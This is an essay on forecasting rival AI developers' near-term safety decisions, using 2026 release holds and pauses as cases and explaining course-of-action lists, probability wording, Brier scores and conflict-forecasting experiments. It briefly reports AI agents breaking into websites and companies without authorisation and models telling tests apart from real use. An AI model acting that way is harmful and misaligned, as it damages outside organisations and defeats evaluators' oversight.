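# Forecasting the near-term safety decisions of rival AI developers

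## What is being forecast, and who needs the forecast

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could use its skill at finding software flaws to repair their own systems. The time they had for repairs depended on how soon competitors would release a similar model. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, estimated in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that this would take six to 18 months.

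Forecasting the near-term safety decisions of rival AI developers means giving a probability for each decision before the developer makes it. The rivals are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. A safety decision is any choice by one of these companies that changes the risk from its models. The forecaster usually works from outside the company, with public documents, press reports and whatever the company chooses to disclose.

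At least for hacking, even the short end of Graham's range was probably too long. On the day he gave the estimate, Axios also reported, from one unnamed source, that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small set of companies. By May the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports similar results for the two models on single hacking tasks, but on a simulated attack against a corporate network GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. Graham's guess was only one input to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. He said that the company had never formally planned a general release of this version, and in the model's system card, the document that describes its tests, Anthropic gave the large jump in capabilities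 as the reason for withholding it. The guess did affect the urgency. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the restricted programme, justified the programme partly by the expectation that such capabilities would soon spread.

### The decisions

Eight kinds of decision matter most.

- Release or hold: OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as its head of safety systems put it to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.
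- Restricted access: Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations.
- Strength of safeguards: in June 2026 Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and against questions on sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).
- Declaring a capability threshold reached: a company has to rule on whether its model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe several companies that added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.
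- Pausing training: OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in September 2026, after disclosing that its AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation.
- Use inside the company: in November 2026 Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
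- Revising a safety policy: Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Some policies contain competitor clauses, which make a company's own safeguards depend on what competitors have done.
- Admitting outside evaluators: Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed the company to giving independent testers ongoing access like that of employees.

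Companies often take several of these decisions at once, and news reports then disagree about what happened. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay. CyberScoop's summary of Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a delay to a model's release. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay to training, and Scripps News reported both that general releases were paused and that the next model's early training had moved from November to January. In the essay announcing these changes, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If a forecaster had given 30% to "Anthropic will pause by December", two honest judges could score that forecast in opposite ways, so a usable forecast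 has to name the decision, the model and the date.

### How near is near-term

Near-term means from a few days to about six months ahead. The upper limit is a convention, but a reasonable one, because a decision within six months will often concern a model that the rival has already trained or is now training, under managers and policies already in place. Further out, the competitive position may have changed. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report that draws on the news agency AFP, notes that only a few months often separate the leading American developers, and that Anthropic puts its lead over the large Chinese ones at six to 12 months. Leads this short explain why people care about a six-week delay.

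Forecasting when a capability will arrive is a different exercise, because forecasters can measure the capability and fit a trend to it. AISI, for instance, estimates the length of hacking task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, and fits a curve to the results of successive models. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. AISI warns that the curve is not a prediction and that its evidence cannot show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

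Safety decisions have no such trend line. A handful of people make them, can reverse them, and may change their minds when they hear what others expect them to do. A developer's capabilities limit its options but don't determine which one it chooses. Anthropic had a Mythos-class model in April and restricted access to it, then had a public one with safeguards on sale in June. Graham's estimate of six to 18 months combined capability with willingness, because he was estimating when other companies would *release* comparable models. If the source on OpenAI was right, OpenAI nearly had the capability in April and was also planning to restrict access.

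### What a forecaster may not know

An outsider may not know a rival's capabilities, what the rival knows about its own models, or what it intends to do. Forecasters need to treat these gaps separately because closing one does little to close the others.

The most familiar gap in forecasters' knowledge is what rivals' models can do. Most of the models that matter for the next few months are unreleased, and even a model that outsiders have tested can change afterward. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), though there had been no new release. That checkpoint was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

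Companies can also learn late what their own models have done. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several examples from 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. Anthropic found that Claude had hacked three organisations only after staff went back through 141,000 evaluation runs. After an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. It is hard to tell from outside when Google learned of the break-ins, and the forecast depends on it. A company that has not noticed an incident has no reason to pause over it, while one that noticed and carried on has revealed something about its threshold for pausing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish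 a test from real use, so even a developer that tests its model may sincerely believe the model is safer than it is.

People argue most about intentions. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the restricted launch "very much a PR play", though he also said he had yet to write something more considered. His explanation and Anthropic's lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic restricted the launch because of the danger, a wide release should wait for safeguards, but if it wanted publicity, the release should come once it has benefited from the attention. Fable 5 doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it came with safeguards but also in under three months.

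Sometimes a company has not made up its mind, so there is no intention to discover. Graham told Axios that Anthropic settled on the form of the Mythos launch after hearing from an even smaller group of early users. In September 2026 a Reuters story, carried in The Standard as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, reported that the company was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum while still evaluating that model's safety. No leak could have revealed the end date of the November delay on the day it was announced, because Amodei said that he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as Johnson reported. A forecaster has to predict what the company will have learned by January and how heavily it will weigh it, and even an employee with full access could only give a probability.

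### Who uses the forecasts, and what errors cost

Rival developers have the most direct use for these forecasts, because whether one slows down may depend on whether the others do. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, and signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the developers' position to a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating, yet each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. The employees describe a looser situation than that. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, forecasting would be pointless because pressing ahead would be a developer's best reply to anything a rival did.

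For such a developer, expecting restraint and meeting a release costs customers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within weeks it had about 13% of the enterprise AI spending that the expense platform Ramp tracks, against about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to The Standard. The opposite error is harder to see afterwards. A developer that wrongly expects a release may cut its own testing short for nothing, and its haste may push the rival into the very release it feared. (The launch of ChatGPT in 2022 is the usual example of one product hurrying others.)

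Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can entrench ineffective measures by acting too early or leave society exposed by waiting for conclusive data. A forecast of rivals' decisions can help governments decide when to act. If officials expect companies to keep a dangerous capability restricted and one of them releases it, hospitals and power grids face new attacks before they have updated their software. If officials prepare for a release that does not come, they spend money and lose credibility, and the next warning gets less attention. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, an executive at the security firm Corridor, guessed that defenders had about six months before open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would catch up. His guess concerns different rivals from Graham's, and a restriction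 at Anthropic or OpenAI would not extend those six months.

Evaluators, the independent or public bodies that test models, have to build tests and assign staff before a model arrives. If a model launches earlier than they expected, they get a few hurried days with it. If it launches later, they may spend their effort on a version that the developer then improves, as happened to AISI with Mythos Preview.

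Investors need the forecasts because a hold postpones revenue. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Scripps News reported that the company's valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion. Investors overpay for shares if they don't foresee a delay, and they sell for too little or miss out on buying if they expect one that never comes.

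### Probabilities, base rates and the Brier score

A probability forecast gives a number for a defined event, such as a 0.7 probability that OpenAI will release a given model to the public by a given date. Unlike a statement such as "OpenAI may well release soon", which can never turn out wrong, probability forecasts can be scored. Scoring requires many forecasts, because a single outcome cannot show whether 0.7 was right. An event with that probability should fail to happen three times in ten.

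The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The forecaster's score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

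Under this rule, exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected score. Suppose the true probability is 0.7. Forecasting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Forecasting 0.9 to sound decisive gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as answering 0.5 every time.

A sensible starting number is the base rate, which is how often this kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* noted that no major developer had called a system too dangerous for the public since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 in 2019. One case in roughly seven years, or 14 half-years, suggests about a 7% chance of another in any given six months. A forecaster who still relied on that figure at the end of August 2026 would have done badly, because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra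 within a month. On a question about whether any major developer would withhold a model over safety, a forecast of 7% would have had a squared error of (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86.

The weakness is in the word "comparable". GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs, while the models of 2026 were breaking into other companies' computers during tests, so the seven quiet years in between were little help in forecasting the autumn. Counting only from April 2026 gives a far higher rate, but from only a handful of cases, and counting holds per model launched gives a lower one. All of these counts omit models that companies shelved without telling anyone.

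The Brier score penalizes forecasts that are too high and too low equally, but one error is generally worse than the other for the people using the forecast. Suppose a government would lose 1 unit by preparing for a rival's release and 10 units by being caught unprepared, and that preparing would prevent the whole 10-unit loss. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the probability of release exceeds 1 in 10, so a forecast of 0.2 justifies it even though the release will probably not happen. An investor with different stakes could reasonably do nothing given the same forecast.

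## How a course-of-action forecast is built

The method for forecasting a rival's options comes largely from military staffs, who often have to prepare for things the enemy will probably not do. The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019) introduces it with a scene based on *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, Ernest Swinton's story of a British lieutenant who has to hold a river crossing with 50 soldiers during the Boer War. A Boer intelligence officer tells his commander what the lieutenant might do, from most to least likely: leave the crossing unguarded until the next day, dig in just beyond it, fortify a village that overlooks it, or occupy the riverbed. Occupying the riverbed comes last because it contradicts British doctrine, but the officer includes it because it would be so dangerous to the Boers. He then asks for scouts to check the riverbed and the village.

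The officer gives no numbers. The Army asks its staffs only to rank an enemy's options, so that the commander isn't surprised, and it holds that nobody can predict which one the enemy will choose. To turn the ranking into a scorable forecast, a forecaster has to add likelihoods and, separately, a statement of how good the evidence is. American intelligence analysts follow rules for both in Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The directive has had technical amendments since, but the Federation of American Scientists' public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no replacement. The Defense Intelligence Agency still tells its analysts to follow it, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*.

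Together these sources give a procedure of eight steps:

1. State a question that an observer could later settle.
2. Describe the rival's goals, constraints and beliefs.
3. List distinct courses of action.
4. Mark the most likely course and the most dangerous one.
5. Give each course a likelihood.
6. Add a confidence label.
7. Name indicators and trigger points.
8. Set a date to review the forecast.

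### The question and the rival

Suppose that on 1 January a developer has finished training a new model and has told customers to expect it by 31 March, but its safety tests are still running. A forecaster could ask whether anyone outside the company will be able to use the model by 31 March, rather than whether the company will act responsibly, which two observers could dispute indefinitely. They can settle the first question if the forecaster has decided beforehand whether paid testers count as outsiders and whether a smaller version of the model counts as the model.

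The Army requires each course of action to answer who, what, when, where, how and why. An outsider can check the first five against events. The "why" should go in the description of the rival rather than in the forecast question, because a company that delays to fix its safeguards and one that delays because it is short of chips may make the same public statement.

The business counterpart of the Army's method is more useful for describing the rival, because the Army's own deals with terrain and artillery. Michael Porter set out the business method in his 1980 book *Competitive Strategy*. According to Martin's *A Framework for Competitor Analysis*, Porter asks about a competitor's future goals, assumptions, current strategy and capabilities. Goals include its attitude to risk, how far its managers agree with one another, and any contracts or regulations that limit its choices. Capabilities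 include how fast it can respond to a competitor and how long it can keep competing hard. Porter counts freedom from stock-market pressure as part of this endurance, so a developer that has just gone public may find a long delay harder to bear than before.

Outsiders most easily leave out the assumptions. Porter asks what a competitor believes about its own position, future demand, and the goals and capabilities of *its* competitors. The invented developer may hurry because it thinks another company is about to launch, even if that company isn't. A forecaster who knows the other company's real plans but not what the developer believes about them will predict the wrong thing. Porter suggests looking for these beliefs in the company's history and its leaders' careers, including how they reacted to past moves by others, which strategies worked for them, and what they have said and written.

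The answers feed what Porter calls a response profile. DePaul University's *The Components of a Competitor Analysis* reduces it to four questions: whether the competitor is satisfied with its position, what moves it is likely to make, where it is vulnerable, and what would provoke its strongest retaliation. These questions were written for companies competing for customers and hardly address safety. A forecaster has to consider safety under organisational values, where a company's public statements are least reliable.

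### Listing the courses

Army staffs test each enemy option against the five criteria they use for their own plans: feasible, acceptable, suitable, distinguishable and complete. For an AI developer, a feasible course is one the company has the means to carry out, and an acceptable course is one whose downsides its leaders would accept. Closing the company for good is feasible but not acceptable, so the forecaster can drop it. A suitable course serves the company's goals as the forecaster has described them, which is a reason to get the description right first. Distinguishable courses differ in a way an observer can see, and a complete course answers the six questions.

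To assign likelihoods to the courses of action, a forecaster must also make sure that they don't overlap and that together they cover everything that could happen. Otherwise, the likelihoods will not add up to 1. The Boer officer could forget an option and still have a useful ranking, but a forecaster who forgets one gives its share of the probability to the others. Forecasters usually avoid this by ending the list with an "anything else" option.

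| Course of action by 31 March | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Public release, with safeguards at least as strong as on the current model | 0.50 |
| Release to selected organisations only | 0.22 |
| No launch outside the company (delay or cancellation) | 0.20 |
| Public release with weaker safeguards | 0.06 |
| Any other launch | 0.02 |

If the company first admits selected organisations and then the public, the forecaster counts the widest access it reaches by the deadline.

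The first line is the most likely course. Which course is most dangerous depends on who the forecast is for. The Army likewise measures danger by how much an enemy option threatens the plan its own side has chosen. A hospital with old software has most to fear from a public release with weak safeguards. A competitor planning its own launch for April has most to fear from a good product released in March, so for that competitor the most likely course is also the most dangerous.

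When time is short, the Army lets staffs develop only these two courses. That shortcut is sensible for a battalion but gives the hospital a poor summary of the table, because it omits the two middle courses, which have a combined probability of 0.42, and gives a 0.06 event the same attention as a 0.50 event. Whether the hospital should prepare for the 0.06 event depends on the stakes. If its costs match those of the government in the earlier example, it should do nothing, because 0.06 is below the 1-in-10 threshold. If being caught unprepared costs 20 times as much as preparing, the threshold falls to 1 in 20 and the hospital should prepare.

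### Putting likelihood into words

Many readers of forecasts want words rather than numbers, but people who agree on a phrase may disagree about the probability it expresses. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, gives an example from his time at the CIA. In March 1951, the board that approved the government's intelligence estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked what odds the board had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shook the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all approved the sentence, what odds they had meant. One said 20 to 80, another said 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

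Kent proposed five terms with numbers attached, running from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about six points) through "probable" (75%, give or take 12) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take five). Some colleagues, whom he called poets, thought this gave language a false precision, and a preface to a later copy of the essay concedes that his effort to quantify did not prevail. ODNI has since adopted something close to it. Its analysts must take their terms from one of two sets:

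| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

ODNI strongly discourages mixing the sets, and an analyst who does so must tell readers that the paired terms mean the same thing. The forecast must include the table because other tables differ. A 58% chance is "likely" under ODNI's scheme but "about even" under Kent's, and a 15% chance falls into a gap between two of Kent's terms. Readers also can't guess the ranges from ordinary usage. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey published with Kent's essay in Kent's journal, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents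 but much disagreement on other terms.

A former analyst objects in The Cipher Brief that nobody can judge human behaviour to within five percentage points, and reports that very few of the thousands of assessments the analyst wrote or edited used ODNI's scale. The objection is fair about the boundaries between bands, though the bands themselves are up to 25 points wide. The scale's rare use may reflect habit. The same analyst puts a number on a verbal probability, calling colleagues "quite unlikely" to use the scale and adding in brackets that this means less than 30% of the time.

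Probability words have a worse fault when predicting rival developers, because they hide changes. If the probability of a delay more than doubles, from 0.21 to 0.44, the word for it is still "unlikely". Kent noticed the related problem that calling an important event with a 30% chance "improbable" sounds more dismissive than the writer intends. The safest practice is to give both the number and the word.

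Kent also wanted to keep the word "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose odds nobody can estimate. He had in mind cases where the other side may not yet have decided, which is common among AI developers. But the likelihoods in a list of courses must add up to 1, so every course needs a number. The forecaster has to give a number and use the confidence label to show how little evidence supports it. ODNI similarly tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements in order to lower the risk of being wrong.

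### Why confidence is a separate label

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how well supported that estimate is. A fair coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, and anyone who has examined the coin can say so with high confidence. A forecaster might also put the chance that a secretive company launches a model this quarter at 0.5, but only because they know almost nothing about the company.

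ODNI bases confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. To prevent confusion, it forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. This sentence breaks the rule: "We have moderate confidence that the company will probably launch by 31 March." Some readers will think "moderate" describes the odds and conclude that a launch is less likely than "probably" implies. A corrected version uses two sentences: "The company will probably launch by 31 March (80%). Our confidence in this judgement is moderate, because the company has announced the date but nobody outside it has seen its test results."

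Analysts can also state their confidence but omit the likelihood. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* examines an American estimate that attached a confidence level to the claim that Iranian military entities "were working under government direction to develop nuclear weapons". The agencies should have given a likelihood unless they knew the claim was true, in which case they had no need to call it an assessment. The paper suggests adding "it is virtually certain that". A confidence label without reasons is hardly better. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, which proved badly wrong, gave confidence levels without explaining them, and the National Intelligence University traces the rule that analysts must explain their confidence to the reforms that followed.

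A confidence label indicates how far the stated likelihood is likely to move when new information arrives. Someone who must act today and cannot learn more should act on the likelihood alone, however much evidence supports it. The label matters to someone who can wait. If the hospital's forecast is 0.06 with low confidence, and a week's inquiry could move it to 0.30 or to zero, the inquiry may be more useful than either preparing for the risk or ignoring it. The Brier score doesn't depend on the label, so a forecaster can attach "high confidence" to every forecast without penalty unless somebody checks whether those forecasts really moved less.

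### Scenarios

A course of action states what the rival does by a date, while a scenario describes the events that lead the rival to do it, with branches where events could go another way. Army staffs use both. They draw an enemy option as a series of snapshots and mark the points where the enemy might switch to a branch (an alternative within the same operation) or go on to a sequel (the operation that follows).

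Suppose someone forecasts that in February the invented developer's testers will discover that its model can break into corporate networks. The safety team will ask for more time, the chief executive will agree, and the launch will slip past March. A competitor, now under less pressure, will hold back its own model as well. The story is easy to believe because each event explains the next. Its readers might well rate it as more likely than other readers would rate the bare statement "there will be no launch by 31 March".

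A detailed story in which a launch slips can't be more likely than the slip itself, because the story is only one way the slip could happen. Each detail that might not happen lowers the story's probability. Suppose the testers have a 0.3 chance of finding a serious problem, the launch slips in half the cases where they do, and the competitor follows in 0.4 of those. The story then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06. The launch slips after a serious finding with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, whether or not the competitor follows. If it also slips in one in 14 of the cases where the testers find nothing, that adds 0.7 × 1/14 = 0.05. The total chance of no launch is therefore 0.20, more than three times the chance of the story.

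Specialists, too, can judge a detailed scenario more likely than one of its parts. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely a suspension was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave a higher estimate, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

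Scenarios are still worth writing after the list is complete. They can uncover a route to a delay that the forecaster had missed, and they show which earlier events could serve as warning signs. The likelihood of each course in the list has to be the sum of the likelihoods of all the branches that end in it, with no extra weight for a branch that is told well.

### Scoring evidence against every hypothesis

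A forecaster who favours one hypothesis will find that most evidence fits it. To counter this, intelligence agencies teach analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, asking whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis. Working by row forces the analyst to ask whether evidence for the favoured hypothesis would have appeared even if that hypothesis were false. The analyst sets aside items that fit every hypothesis and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence *against* it. The analyst then checks whether the result depends on one or two doubtful items and notes what future events would overturn it.

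Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is a good test case. The company said it restricted access because of the model's abilities, while Schneier attributed the decision to a desire for publicity. A third possible explanation, added here to complete the table, is that the company lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

| Evidence | Danger | Publicity | Too little computing power |
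|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gave the jump in abilities as its reason | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| AISI's tests confirmed strong hacking skills | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| A public model of the same class, with safeguards, followed within three months | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| *To look for:* general sale of the same model with no new safeguards | inconsistent | consistent | consistent |
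| *To look for:* restrictions that long outlast the press attention | consistent | inconsistent | consistent |

The first three rows, which people based their arguments on, do not distinguish between the hypotheses. A company that wanted publicity would also have cited the danger. The last two rows would distinguish between them better, but neither could be evidence against a shortage of computing power, so the forecaster needs another sign, such as very heavy use by the selected partners.

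The table has weaknesses too. "Consistent" covers everything from "what one would expect" to "not ruled out". A company that merely wanted attention might have had a mediocre model, so AISI's results are somewhat more probable if the danger was the real reason, but the table marks them "consistent" with both explanations. Analysts who count the inconsistent cells can also count one anonymous source three times because three newspapers quoted it. The method works best when only one hypothesis can be true, but Anthropic may have had all three motives. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, which names Heuer and Kent among the architects of these methods, warns that they can turn into a bureaucratic performance, and it is easy to complete a table neatly just for show. Whether the technique improves accuracy is a matter for experiments.

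### Indicators and a worked update

An indicator is an observable sign that is more probable under one course of action than under another. The more the two probabilities differ, the more diagnostic the indicator is. A chief executive's statement that safety comes first is worthless as an indicator of delay, because chief executives say it before launches too. The best indicators are hard to fake. Army staffs have to allow for denial and deception, and the same applies to forecasts about developers, because a developer that knows others are watching can leak a false date more easily than it can cancel contracts.

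Suppose the invented developer has scheduled a briefing for its largest customers, and the forecaster wants to know how a postponement would change the forecast. The prior, meaning the forecast before this evidence, is a 0.20 probability of no launch by 31 March. Assume that companies postpone such briefings in 60% of cases where a launch delay follows and in 30% of other cases.

In 100 such situations, the launch would be delayed in 20, and 12 of those would include a postponed briefing. The launch would go ahead in the other 80, and 24 of those would include a postponed briefing. The briefing would therefore be postponed in 36 situations, 12 of which end in delay, so the new forecast after a postponement is 12/36, or 0.33. If the briefing goes ahead as planned, the forecast falls to 8/64, or 0.125, because eight of the remaining 64 situations end in delay.

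The same calculation is quicker in odds. A probability of 0.20 is odds of 1:4. The indicator is twice as common before a delay as otherwise (0.6/0.3), so seeing it doubles the odds to 1:2, a probability of 0.33. If the indicator is absent, the multiplier is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and the odds fall from 1:4 to 1:7.

When the probability of no launch rises to 0.33, the probabilities of the other courses must fall so that the total stays at 1. If the postponed briefing is equally likely under each of those courses, their probabilities all fall by the same proportion. Public release with strong safeguards drops from 0.50 to about 0.42 but remains the most likely course.

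Checking the indicator improves accuracy only slightly. If the prior is right, a forecaster who stays at 0.20 can expect a Brier score of 0.16, and one who checks the indicator and moves to 0.33 or 0.125 can expect 0.15. An indicator that is twice as common before delays as before punctual launches usually leaves the forecaster on the same side of 50%, and the figures behind it are guesses from a handful of cases. If companies postpone briefings before 45% of punctual launches rather than 30%, a postponement raises the forecast only to 0.25.

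A second indicator helps only if it adds new information. One with the same 60% and 30% likelihoods, independent of the first given the outcome, would raise the forecast from 0.33 to 0.50. A second newspaper report of the same postponed briefing should not change the forecast. If no postponement is reported, the forecast should drop to 0.125 only if the forecaster knows that the briefing took place, because hearing nothing about it is weaker evidence.

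### Trigger points and the review date

A trigger point is an event, named in advance, that should change the forecast or is likely to make the rival act. The postponed briefing is the first kind, and the forecaster can write down on 1 January that the forecast will move to 0.33 if the company postpones. Fixing the number early makes it harder to explain the event away later. A competitor's launch is the second kind, because it may push the developer to hurry. For this kind, the forecaster gives a conditional forecast, for example that the chance of no launch falls to 0.10 if a competitor releases a comparable model before 15 February.

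The forecast user's own decisions can also be triggers. Army staffs consider how the presence and actions of US forces will affect the enemy's options. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to announce a delay needs two forecasts of its rival, one assuming the announcement and one assuming none.

The review date is a reminder to update the forecast even if there has been no news, because time passing without a launch is itself evidence. Suppose that a launch, if it happens before the deadline, is equally likely on each of the 90 days. After 60 days without one, two-thirds of the original 0.80 probability of a launch is gone, leaving about 0.27, while the 0.20 for no launch is unchanged. The probability of no launch should therefore rise to 0.20/0.47, or about 0.43. The rise is smaller if the company is more likely to launch close to its announced date, but a forecaster who still gives 0.20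 in early March has probably forgotten to review the forecast.

ODNI expects analysts to tell readers at each review whether a judgement has changed and what new information or reasoning changed it. For a course-of-action forecast, that means keeping every old number with its date, so that the forecaster can later score the January and March forecasts separately.

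## Experiments on predicting other people's decisions

Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong produced much of the experimental evidence on predicting an opponent's choices. They gave people descriptions of real disputes, with the names disguised, and asked what the parties would decide. People who only read and thought about a dispute did little better than guessing, while groups who acted it out were right about twice as often.

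### Acting out a conflict

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), the first large comparison, used six conflicts, each between a few decision-makers with much at stake. They included Dutch artists seeking more money from their government and American football players fighting team owners over revenue. Green asked for the most likely decision from a short list.

Green compared three ways of answering. Some participants read the description and used their own judgement. Twenty-one game theorists, who study mathematical models of strategic choice, got the same material and could use any method. Another 933 people played the people in the dispute and interacted until they reached a decision, which Green counted as their forecast. He later called this method simulated interaction. In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) recommends that players be somewhat similar to the people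 they represent, but Green's players were students, who are not very similar to football-team owners.

Armstrong (2002) reanalysed the results in *Assessing Game Theory*, leaving out one of the six conflicts because it had no second party to interact with. Across the other five, the role players were right 61% of the time and the game theorists 28%, which was no better than chance. Other commentators suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theory better, so Green added three of the kinds that game theorists had chosen for their own forecasting studies: an employee's pay grievance, the telephone company Alltel's 2001 attempt to take over a smaller one, and a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates.

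The game theorists did better on the new conflicts, at 39%. But over all eight they were right 31% of the time, the same as students who used their own judgement, while simulated interaction was right 62% of the time. Green's (2005) *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* also found no benefit from experience. Game theorists with less than five years in the field were right 38% of the time and the rest 29%. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, mostly academics, students and managers, how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for students acting out the conflict.

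Repeating the simulation made the forecasts much more accurate. Green took the most common simulation result for each conflict, and it was correct for seven of the eight, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer.

### Thinking in the other side's role, and using analogies

A single forecaster can imagine being each party to a dispute in turn, which is easier than gathering a group to act it out. Green and Armstrong tested this method in *Role Thinking* with nine conflicts. They asked 27 postgraduates at a naval college, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students to consider how each party would see the situation before predicting its decision. The naval postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

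Both methods make people consider each party's point of view, so the comparison suggests that the interaction accounts for the difference in results. One person working alone can list what the nurses and the hospital managers want, but would find it harder to foresee what the nurses will accept after the managers have refused them twice. This casts doubt on the step of the course-of-action method in which a forecaster describes a rival's goals and beliefs. The description may still be necessary, but the experiment gives no reason to think that a careful one is enough to predict what the rival will do.

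Another method, structured analogies, needs no actors. An administrator asks experts to list as many past conflicts similar to the new one as they can, rate how similar each is, and match each past outcome to a possible outcome of the new conflict. The administrator, not the expert, derives the forecast from these answers, which makes it harder for an expert to ignore a precedent that doesn't fit their view. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested the method on eight conflicts. Its forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts who used no method. Letting experts collaborate did not improve accuracy.

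| Method | Conflicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 8 | 28% |
| Students, own judgement | 8 | 31% |
| Game theorists | 8 | 31% |
| Experts, own judgement | 8 | 32% |
| Naval postgraduates, thinking in roles | 9 | 31% |
| Students, thinking in roles | 9 | 33% |
| Experts, structured analogies | 8 | 46% |
| Students, simulated interaction | 8 | 62% |

For forecasts about AI developers, 46% is the safer figure for analogies, and even that may be generous. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* gives 60%, nearly level with simulated interaction, but that figure covers only experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Few forecasters can have direct experience of an AI company deciding whether to withhold a model.

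### How much weight the experiments can bear

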